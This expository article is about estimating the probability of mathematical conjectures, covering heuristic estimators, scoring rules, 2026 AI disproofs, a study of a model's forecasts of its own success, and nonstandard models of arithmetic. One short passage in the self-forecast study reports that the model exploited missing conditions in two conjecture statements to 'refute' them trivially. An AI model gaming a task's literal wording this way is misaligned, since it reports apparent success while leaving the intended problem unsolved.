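Let a be the larger of a and b. Then cⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range that contains aⁿ whole numbers. Exactly a of these have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about (2^(1/n) − 1) · a of them are nth powers. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected number of solutions for this a is

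a · (2^(1/n) − 1) · a / aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1) / aⁿ⁻².

For n above 3, the sum of these terms over all a is finite. Christiano and colleagues calculate a 2.8 percent chance that any solution exists for n = 4, 0.14 percent for n = 5, and 0.005 percent for all larger exponents together.

The estimate for n = 4 changes with further arguments. The smallest case that contributes is a = 6, and it has no solution, which lowers the estimate to 2.3 percent. Any solution with a common factor reduces to a smaller one, so only numbers without common factors need counting, and the estimate falls to 1.4 percent. Sums and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7 percent. Every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2 percent. Checking more small cases then lowers it quickly, since they contribute most of the estimate.

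For n = 3, the expected number of solutions for each a is about 0.26/a. The sum of these terms is infinite, but it grows slowly, by only about 0.6 for each tenfold increase in the range of a. For a up to one million, the estimate is about three solutions, but there are none. If the estimate were right, the probability of that would be about 5 percent. This casts some doubt on the estimate but doesn't refute it, and the method still implies that a solution exists with probability 1.

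The mistake is to treat solutions for different a as independent. Suppose a³ + b³ = c³, and write x for a³ and y for b³. Then

(x³ + 6x²y + 3xy² − y³)³ + (−x³ + 3x²y + 6xy² + y³)³ = (3abc(x² + xy + y²))³,

so every solution produces a much larger one. A more careful argument shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians knew this centuries before they could prove Fermat's last theorem for every exponent.

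Christiano and colleagues regard so drastic a revision as unusual. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The same kind of estimate predicts infinitely many exceptions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest exception is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians decide informally when to presume independence and which corrections to accept, but a mathematical intuition module would need exact rules. Christiano and colleagues ask for a program, called a heuristic estimator, that does for such arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. It takes an expression for a number X and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess E(X) based on those arguments. For a conjecture, X is 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, so the guess is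 a probability. The estimator does not find the arguments itself.

They want it to have six properties:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: E(aX + bY) = a · E(X) + b · E(Y) for any constants a and b.
- Estimates respect proofs. If someone proves that X is at least 0, there is a form of the proof that keeps E(X) from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
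- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, then E(XY) = E(X) · E(Y).

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) illustrate how new arguments should change an estimate. Let X be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anything is known about the digits, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 returns it to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

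The first proof moved the estimate away from the truth, although it was valid and the estimator used it correctly. No reasonable estimator can avoid this, so the list does not require every argument to improve the estimate. Someone who chooses which arguments to supply can therefore mislead an estimator, much as a troll can mislead a reasoner by choosing which theorems to announce.

Linearity and respect for proofs are hard to combine. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the average of XY is 0.9, the average of YZ is also 0.9, and no argument says anything about XZ. The presumption of independence makes the average of XZ equal to 0. By linearity, the estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

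1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

But squares are never negative. Replacing −1.2 with 0 would respect the proof of this but break linearity, because the estimates of the parts would still add up to −1.2. It would also discard the estimator's information about the parts.

A better default for XZ in this example is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42 for the square. Christiano, Neyman and Xu could not extend this fix to relationships among many quantities without an exponential increase in running time. They did not prove that the six properties are incompatible, but they knew of no estimator that had all six.

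### Results since 2022

Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an estimator that achieves linearity for Boolean circuits, which are networks of operations such as "and" and "or". It estimates how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. It collects equations that relate the circuit to versions of it with some inputs fixed, and makes its estimate consistent with the estimates it would have given for those versions.

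The 2024 paper by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Before the estimator receives the proof about √101, its prediction of its later estimate should equal its current estimate, 90. If it predicted a higher estimate, it should already have raised its current one. But a program could meet this requirement trivially by treating questions about its own output as a special case.

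The paper therefore also considers errors over a collection of problems and requires them to be unrelated to a few simple predictors. Meeting this requirement can take a lot of computation. Computing an accurate linear estimator for the average product of several normally distributed quantities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions about the predictors, but the general case remains open.

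The Alignment Research Center, where much of this work took place, has since adopted a narrower goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling in understanding the outputs of neural networks. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable parameters, and the obvious way to estimate its average output is to run it on many random inputs. The centre's researchers want to estimate the average from the formula's structure instead. According to the centre's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, their "matching sampling principle" is that for every network design and level of precision, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a conjecture.

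The best results so far are for networks with random parameters. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests a method that tracks selected correlations between intermediate values in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The method beats sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, and in some cases matches its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. Its advantage is larger for rare outputs, which a sample may miss altogether.

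Trained networks are harder to estimate because training gives them structure that an estimator has to discover. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that doing as well as sampling on one trained network with only 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough. All these tests concern averages that brute force can also approximate. They show that the presumption of independence can become a precise and competitive method in a restricted setting, but they give no probability for any open conjecture.

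### Conjectures that computation supported

One of Pólya's own conjectures shows the danger of extrapolating from examples. In 1919 he suggested that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, but it doesn't fail until n = 906,150,257.

A random model would have given reason to doubt the conjecture, because if "odd" and "even" came up like heads and tails, the lead would switch between them infinitely often. But coin tosses would almost certainly break the pattern much sooner than it actually breaks. The pattern lasts longer because "odd" has a systematic lead of about 0.68√n, which fluctuations only occasionally cancel.

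The Mertens conjecture, from 1897, uses a similar tally. Numbers with a repeated prime factor count as 0, and the others count as +1 if they have an even number of prime factors and −1 if they have an odd number. The conjecture is that for every n above 1, the total up to n lies strictly between −√n and √n. Computer checks have confirmed this up to 10¹⁶. But a sum of coin tosses goes beyond such a bound infinitely often, which suggests that the conjecture is false. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that it is, though nobody has found a specific n at which it fails.

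The coin-toss model gets the timing wrong here too. At any particular large n, a total of coin tosses would have about a 20 percent chance of exceeding the bound, so a failure should have appeared long before 10¹⁶. The total is more accurately described as a sum of waves, one for each zero of the function in the Riemann hypothesis. If the waves are independent, they eventually line up strongly enough to break the bound, but only very rarely. Odlyzko and te Riele's proof depended on finding such a near-alignment.

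The third example compares the number of primes up to x with a standard estimate, the sum of 1/ln t for t up to x. For x = one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the actual count is 78,498. The estimate has been too high at every point anyone has computed, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that it first becomes too low somewhere below 10^(10^(10^34)), a bound now known as Skewes's number. Later calculations found that it is too low near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, which is far beyond any direct count.

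A correction to the random model explains most of the excess. The sum of 1/ln t approximates a count in which each square of a prime also counts as one half. There are 168 primes up to 1,000 and therefore 168 squares of primes up to one million, so the correction subtracts 84, which leaves an error of 46. Fluctuations only occasionally outweigh this correction. Squares of primes also explain why slightly more primes leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4, a pattern Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853. Every square of an odd prime leaves remainder 1, so if primes and their powers together are split evenly between the two remainders, slightly more of the primes alone must leave remainder 3.

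### Which statements the method can reach

For Goldbach's conjecture, the expected number of ways to write n as a sum of two primes grows much faster than its fluctuations, so the total risk of failure beyond the checked range is tiny. In these other conjectures, the fluctuations grow about as fast as the margin, so the risk does not shrink toward zero as n grows. A heuristic estimate for a Π1 statement should therefore add up the chances of failure over all unchecked numbers. The statement is probably true if the sum is small, and almost certainly false if the sum is infinite and the cases are independent, however many cases have passed.

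The method can also handle Π2 statements such as the twin prime conjecture when it predicts infinitely many examples. It applies less directly to P ≠ NP, where there is no obvious list of independent chances to add up. Gowers instead argues that P = NP would be strange. One standard task is to satisfy as many conditions as possible at once, where each condition can be satisfied in three ways. A fast algorithm can satisfy about 7/8 of them, and Johan Håstad proved that a fast algorithm for any larger fraction would make P equal to NP. If P did equal NP, it would be odd that researchers find 7/8 easy and cannot get past it. Nobody knows how to turn this argument about unexplained coincidences into a definite number.

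The method can also apply to statements that have no proof. Christiano and colleagues imagine a complicated function f that returns 0 or 1 with no apparent pattern. They consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1 percent of the first N values of f are ones. If the values behave like coin tosses, the claim is almost certainly true. But a proof would have to use some structure in f, and f may have none. They suspect that true statements with no proof are common for this reason.

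The consistency of ZFC is a harder case. ZFC has infinitely many proofs, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, ZFC would almost certainly be inconsistent. The usual reply is that the axioms describe sets built up in stages from simpler ones, which gives a reason to expect the axioms to be consistent. Christiano and colleagues say they cannot tell how much weight a good estimator would give this argument.

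They think the method covers much of ordinary number theory. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in the field, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. They also suspect that every true statement has some heuristic argument that makes it at least plausible, so that nothing in mathematics is true by coincidence, but they doubt that anyone could prove this.

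An agent that used these estimates directly would be overconfident, because assigning probability 1 to there being infinitely many twin primes ignores the possibility of a connection like the one behind Fermat's equation for cubes. The module would need to estimate separately, from past cases, how often such connections occur. A logical inductor could in principle do this by learning how far to trust each kind of heuristic argument.

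The method is of almost no use for the continuum hypothesis, which has no sequence of checkable cases whose chances of failure one could add up and no table of results against which to test a random model.

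## How well people and AI systems judge open conjectures

A module that learns from past cases how far to trust heuristic arguments needs a record of earlier judgements and their outcomes. Such records are scarce, and most concern something other than whether a conjecture is true, such as whether someone will settle it by a certain date, or whether a particular person or AI system can settle it with the time and tools available. The probabilities of these three things can differ greatly.

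### Scoring forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives four conjectures probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and only the first turns out to be true. Researchers commonly score such forecasts in three ways.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The squared differences here are 0.01, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.36, so the score is 0.385. A perfect score is 0, and this forecaster would have done better by always answering 0.5, which guarantees a score of 0.25.

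Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping forecasts into bands, finding the gap between each band's average forecast and the share of its statements that turned out to be true, and averaging the gaps, weighted by band size. Half of the statements forecast at 0.9 turned out to be true, a gap of 0.4, and none of those forecast at 0.6 did, a gap of 0.6. The two bands are the same size, so the ECE is 0.5.

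AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the forecaster ranked the statements. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The true conjecture received the same forecast as one false conjecture and a higher forecast than the other two, so the AUROC is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

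If the forecaster had halved all four probabilities, the Brier score would have fallen to 0.17 but the AUROC would have stayed at 0.83. A forecaster can therefore rank statements well and still be badly calibrated. The reverse is also possible, since a forecaster who gives every statement the overall frequency has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

### What mathematicians have predicted

The best-known record of expert opinion on an open conjecture is Gasarch's series of three polls on whether P equals NP. Gasarch (2002) collected answers from 100 people in the first poll. The third appeared in 2019 as a guest column in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

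| Poll | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP as a share of all answers | P ≠ NP as a share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 61 | 9 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 126 | 12 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 109 | 15 | 88% | 88% |

The rise from 61 to 88 percent comes almost entirely from the disappearance of people who answered "don't know", "don't care" or "independent of the axioms", and the last column hardly changes. Gasarch first used an online form in 2019, and he suspects that it made people feel obliged to choose a side. *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a post on a computational complexity blog, nevertheless cites the rise as growing confidence that P ≠ NP.

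The share of people who vote for a conjecture also doesn't show how probable they think it is. If 88 percent of people vote for P ≠ NP, each of those voters could be 55 percent sure or 99 percent sure. In Gasarch's poll, 99 percent of the respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87 percent of the others. Only 55 percent of these experts expected a solution before 2100, compared with 69 percent of the others.

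News that someone has settled a conjecture can change the probability that it is true. In one question, Gasarch asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three respected researchers telling them that someone had resolved the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch would have switched too, because a single clever algorithm could suddenly prove P = NP, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP seems very far away.

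Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives P ≠ NP a probability of 0.9. She thinks the chance of a proof appearing tomorrow is one in a million if P ≠ NP, and one in 100,000 if P = NP. When she hears that the problem has been resolved, her probability for P = NP should rise from 0.1 to

(0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.53.

In these polls, only the predictions about dates can be checked so far. In the first poll, 79 people answered the question of when a solution would come, and 17 of them named a date before 2020. All 17 were wrong, but most of the other predictions can't be scored yet.

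Forecasts based on past conjectures have not done obviously better. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) reports that *New Scientist* analysed a small set of solved conjectures in 2010 and estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024. Nobody did. One miss is weak evidence against a 50 percent forecast, but the method has a weakness because its sample excludes conjectures that remain unsolved.

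The evidence on how well people judge whether a conjecture is true is mostly anecdotal. *Guess Which Way?* asks whether famous problems turned out the way mathematicians had guessed, and gives the four colour theorem as one that did. (Four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ.) Nobody seems to have collected and later scored numerical probabilities that mathematicians gave to open conjectures.

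### The disproofs of 2026

Several surprises in 2026 show why such a collection would be useful. In 1946 Paul Erdős considered n points in the plane and asked how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a square grid, suitably scaled, give about n^(1 + c/ln ln n) pairs for some constant c, and this exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0 there are at most n^(1+ε) such pairs once n is large enough.

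On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above 0 and infinitely many n. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon and Bloom, 2026) gives a shorter version of the argument that mathematicians have checked. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin then obtained an explicit exponent of 1.014114, and that the best known upper limit is 4/3.

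Researchers have also translated the disproof into Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that takes two earlier theorems as given. An independent version of about 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems.

OpenAI describes the near-optimality of square grids as the "prevailing belief" since Erdős's original work, but nobody seems to have recorded how strong that belief was. Small examples could not have tested it well, because the grid's exponent is above 1 and falls so slowly that it can be distinguished from a fixed exponent above 1 only for enormous n. The disproof uses infinite towers of number systems from algebraic number theory, a kind of structure that a heuristic estimate can miss.

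Mathematicians may also have had a reason to hope that Erdős was right. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts thought a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new ideas that apply elsewhere. This preference could lead mathematicians to focus on finding proofs and miss counterexamples, although nobody has shown that it did so here.

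The Jacobian conjecture was refuted two months later. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original. Adamczewski (2026) notes in *OEIS Open* that on July 19 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. As with Erdős's conjecture, there seems to be no poll of how confident experts had been.

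People disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the sum-product conjecture, without AI, according to the blog post *Would Erdos have been happy with the resolution of the Erdos Unit Distance Problem?* The conjecture is roughly that for any large finite set of numbers, either the pairwise sums or the pairwise products must take nearly as many different values as possible.

The cycle double cover conjecture, by contrast, turned out to be true. It says that in any network where the ends of each link stay connected if that link is removed, some collection of closed loops uses every link exactly twice. *Beyond the Library* describes a formalised proof.

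Someone who had given each of these four conjectures a probability of 0.9 would have been right about one and wrong about three. Their Brier score would have been 0.61, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5 (lower is better). But these four are not a fair test, because their resolutions attracted attention, and a surprising disproof attracts more attention than an expected proof.

### How often a new conjecture is false as written

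A random sample avoids this problem. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, most of them posted since February 2026. They used language models to remove conjectures that were already settled or that the papers mentioned only as background. They then chose 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each.

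Three OpenAI models tried in turn to prove or refute the conjectures. The second and third worked only on those still unresolved and also received the earlier attempts.

| Attempt | Model | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 |
| Total | | 70 | 55 |

No expert verified these 125 proposals. Each proposal went to a new copy of the model that had produced it for review, and 84 percent passed. Jenne and colleagues warn that a model and its copy may make the same mathematical errors, and that the totals do not measure how many open problems the models solved.

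Judging from the pass rates for the separate attempts, roughly 58 counterexamples and 47 proofs survived. If all of these are correct, between 29 and 76 percent of the sampled conjectures are false as written. The upper bound is 76 percent because any conjecture without a surviving proof could still be false. Counterexamples also fell from 60 percent of the proposals in the first attempt to 35 percent in the third. As with any selection of settled statements, the proportion found false depends on how hard someone has searched.

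Even the lower figure is weak evidence of how often mathematicians are wrong about the claims they intended to make. Some counterexamples were objects that a specialist would probably have excluded without saying so, such as a group with one element or a graph with one vertex. The reviewing models classified about 60 percent of the surviving counterexamples from the first two attempts as "off-the-shelf", meaning examples that a specialist would routinely try. They also judged that in a significant portion of these, the author had plausibly meant to exclude the case. According to one review, a counterexample depended on a missing hypothesis and did not refute the intended geometric conjecture.

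A module would therefore need to distinguish the literal statement from the idea behind it. The literal statement may deserve a much lower probability, since one forgotten condition makes it false. This matters less for Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have examined for centuries, than for one from a preprint posted last month. Jenne and colleagues add that nobody may have seriously tried to prove a new conjecture.

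Formal statements avoid some of this vagueness. Adamczewski, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested models on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, all written in Lean. A model succeeds if it proves either the conjecture or its negation, and a program checks the proof. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30 percent). With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random subset of 100.

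The solutions include proofs and disproofs. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun asked how many of the numbers 2ᵏ − k, taken in order from k = 1, are needed to give every possible remainder on division by n. He conjectured that the answer is always less than 2(p − 1), where p is the nth prime. A model showed that this fails at n = 550,172. Another conjecture, about gaps between numbers of a special type, was refuted by an example at position 162,178,349,052,694 in its sequence.

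Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. One conjecture is that a sequence agrees, after a shift, with another shown in a published figure. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was trivial. Adamczewski thinks it likely that at least some of the 492 statements contain errors, and that such statements are easier to resolve than correct ones. Most of the conjectures have probably received little attention, so the results do not show how often well-studied conjectures are false.

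### A model's forecasts of its own success

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, scored the probabilities that an AI model gave before it tried to settle open conjectures. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces using calculus, with half little known and half moderately well known. The list was to include only conjectures that the model estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of proving or disproving, and the model gave a probability for each. It made the list on August 12, 2026, and worked on the problems until September 1, with access to the web and calculation software.

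Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 problems from the main analysis. Eight were no longer open when the model gave its forecasts, because published papers had solved six and the model had solved two while making the list. Three others did not state a clear true-or-false question. The last two statements each left out a condition, and the model had exploited the omission. One was a conjecture about an equation with a parameter a. The statement allowed a = 0, which turns the equation into 0 = 0, so the model could refute it with a function unrelated to the intended problem.

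That left 87 conjectures. The model's average forecast was 0.617, so it should have solved about 54. It solved 9, or 10.3 percent.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351 and the ECE was 0.513. A constant forecast of 0.103, the observed frequency, would have had a Brier score of 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.09. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, but even a forecast of zero for every problem would have scored 0.103.

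The ranking looks better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. But the ranking carried little information. Replacing every forecast with the actual share solved in its band would have given a Brier score of about 0.083, only 0.01 better than the constant forecast.

The ranking may also be partly luck. One argument solved two linked problems and another solved three, so the nine successes represent about six separate ideas. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for groups of related problems, using a slightly larger set of 92, the 95 percent interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value for random ranking. They did not specify how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it spent more on those it considered promising, its forecasts would look better than they were.

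The overconfidence is much clearer, although the way the model chose the problems may have increased it. Anyone who picks the problems that look easiest will tend to include some that are harder than they look. The study also provides no evidence about other models, or about problems to which this model would have assigned a probability below 0.5.

Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a proof. In one case, it put the probability of settling whether a certain surface has index four (the number of independent ways to deform the surface that reduce its area) at 0.85. It reduced the question to the signs of two explicit quantities but could not determine them. People make this mistake too, but a module that gave every promising reduction a high probability of success would waste much of its effort.

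Each forecast gave the probability that the model itself would settle a problem, whether by proof or disproof. The model gave 0.55 to a conjecture that a surface's area and genus (its number of holes) limit how small its index can be. It then disproved the conjecture by constructing surfaces whose area grows without limit while their index stays at 1. The study counts this as a success for the forecast, although a forecast of 0.55 that the conjecture was true would have been on the wrong side. Other people settled three more of the 87 problems after the model gave its forecasts, and the study rightly counts these as failures for the model.

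Jenne and colleagues tested a forecast closer to this second kind. A language model had scored how likely an attempt in the near future was to resolve each conjecture. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures that the models later claimed to prove and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

### Testing probabilities without the answers

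Researchers can detect some faults in a forecaster's probabilities before anyone knows the truth. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, so researchers can ask a model for both and check the sum. Li, He and Li (2026) did this for two AI systems in *Beyond Calibration*, using questions about ordinary language and medical research. Each question had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied.

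The first system, Jev, returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. The second system, the language model Qwen3.8-27B, did worse, and its error depended on how Li and colleagues obtained the probabilities. The average error was 0.122 when they prompted the model to write out its probabilities. It was 0.293 when they used the model's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no" as its next word, and with this method the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

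This kind of incoherence is not universal. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for negations almost perfectly.

The same test would work for open conjectures, including those that nobody will ever settle. It could also cover other logical relations, for example by checking that a model never gives a conjecture a higher probability than one of its known consequences. But passing such tests is not evidence of good judgement, since a model that gives every statement and its negation a probability of 0.5 satisfies the rule perfectly.

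No one seems to have published a study that collected an AI model's probabilities for open conjectures and scored them after the conjectures were settled. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* would suit such a study because they are stated exactly and either a proof or a disproof counts as settling them. A researcher could ask one model for its probabilities and then have other models search for proofs and disproofs. At Claude Opus 4.8's success rate, however, only 147 of the 492 forecasts could be scored, and those would be disproportionately about conjectures that are easy to settle.

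## Arithmetical statements that the accepted axioms leave open

Forecasters can learn from conjectures that are eventually settled, but some statements about the natural numbers may never be. Sometimes a stronger system can prove a statement that a weaker one cannot. For example, PA cannot prove that PA is consistent, but ZFC can, because it proves that PA's axioms are all true in some structure and that logic never leads from true statements to false ones. No equally accepted system proves that ZFC is consistent, so a reasoner needs some other basis for assigning that statement a probability.

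### Numbers after all the ordinary numbers

The consistency of ZFC can be stated in arithmetic as the claim that no natural number codes a proof of a contradiction from ZFC, so its truth depends on which objects count as natural numbers. PA's axioms also hold in nonstandard models, which contain elements besides the standard natural numbers.

*Logical Pinpointing*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, gives a way to picture them. Start with the chain 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every number has a next number, 0 comes after nothing, and no two numbers have the same next number. These rules still allow a separate chain that has no beginning:

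..., c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2, ...

In a nonstandard model of PA, every member of this chain is larger than every ordinary number. There are infinitely many such chains, since c + c is too far above c to be on the same one.

PA is a first-order theory, so "for every" and "there is" apply to numbers but not to properties of numbers. No first-order axioms can exclude the extra chains. To prove this, we can list all the first-order sentences that are true of the standard numbers and add "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1" and so on. Any finite part of this list is true in the standard numbers if c is a large enough ordinary number. By the compactness theorem, the whole list is true in some structure, and in that structure c is larger than every ordinary number.

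Suppose a computer searches through all ZFC proofs for a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the search never stops. But "the search stops" is still true in some nonstandard models of PA, because there the search stops at a nonstandard step, which comes after every ordinary finite step and which no real computer would ever reach.

Nonstandard models affect what a probability means. Suppose ZFC is consistent, and a coherent reasoner that is certain of every theorem of PA gives ZFC's consistency a probability of 0.9. PA proves that each standard step of a computer search for a contradiction in ZFC finds nothing, so the remaining 0.1 is entirely on nonstandard models. That 0.1 is therefore wrong as the probability that the computer will find a contradiction.

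### Whether second-order logic helps

Second-order logic also allows the phrase "for every property", so a single induction axiom can cover all properties, not just those that the language of PA can express. One such property is being on the chain that starts at 0. It holds for 0, and if it holds for a number, it holds for the next, so by induction every number is on that chain. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that all structures satisfying axioms of this kind are copies of the standard numbers.

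This works only if "every property" really covers every property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* describes another interpretation, using "general models", in which the phrase covers only a particular collection of properties. If that collection omits "being on the chain that starts at 0", the extra chains are no longer ruled out.

The usual rules of proof are valid under both interpretations. Yudkowsky explains in *Second-Order Logic* that these rules prove the same statements as a first-order theory with two sorts of object, numbers and collections of numbers. *Infinitesimally False*, a later post that Demski co-wrote, similarly points out that any axiom system people actually use to reason about the real numbers is equivalent to a first-order one.

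One speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue defends second-order logic by appealing to physical time. He expects that a machine searching PA for a contradiction will never stop, because he expects to experience only standard times. The other speaker replies that first-order set theory supports the same prediction, since it proves that PA is consistent. The defender then asks about a machine that searches set theory itself for a contradiction. Predicting that this machine will run forever requires a stronger theory, and the same question arises about that one. He argues that anyone who keeps making such predictions is assuming that only standard times exist. His opponent thinks this amounts to believing that one lives inside a model of set theory.

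In *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, Väänänen (2012) finds it very difficult to see any real difference between the two views. He analyses internal categoricity, which means roughly that if two people share a language and accept induction for everything it can express, they can prove that their natural numbers match. This settles disagreements between the two of them, but a sceptic can still interpret their whole shared language in a nonstandard way.

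Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can carry out addition in a countable nonstandard model of PA. One could therefore try to answer the sceptic by defining the standard numbers as the ones that programs can add. But this definition requires a program to finish each addition in a finite number of steps, and the sceptic is asking what "finite" means.

A designer therefore cannot make a module's statements refer to the standard numbers just by writing its axioms in second-order notation. The designer can instead require that the module's probability for a Π1 statement equal its probability that no computer search, however long, would find a counterexample. By the Sawin-Demski theorem, a module whose probabilities a program can approximate cannot meet this standard perfectly without becoming nearly certain of some falsehoods. It can still come close if it starts with a high enough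 probability that ZFC is consistent.

### Scoring a forecast that nobody can confirm

The consistency of ZFC is a Π1 statement, so checking cases could refute it but never confirm it. Suppose one forecaster gives it a probability of 0.9 and another 0.999. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Outcome | Forecast of 0.9 | Forecast of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a contradiction | 0.81 | 0.998 |
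| No contradiction ever appears, and the judges wait for certainty | No score | No score |
| No contradiction appears by a deadline, and the judges count ZFC as consistent | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

With the deadline, the more confident forecaster scores better, but the rule rewards predicting whether anyone will find a contradiction in time rather than whether ZFC is consistent. Someone who thought ZFC was inconsistent, but that the shortest contradiction was too long for anyone to find, should still give its consistency a probability close to 1 under this rule.

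A more honest question is whether someone will find a contradiction by 2100. Suppose both forecasters think that a contradiction, if there is one, has a 10 percent chance of being found by then. Their probabilities that nobody will find one are then 0.99 and 0.9999. If nobody does, an observer who trusted them equally before should favour the second forecaster by only 1.01 to 1.

The history of other formal systems is more informative. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had begun publishing in 1893. Others found contradictions in Alonzo Church's 1932 system in 1935 and in Per Martin-Löf's 1971 theory of types in 1972. No one has found a contradiction in ZFC, which has had roughly its present form since the 1920s.

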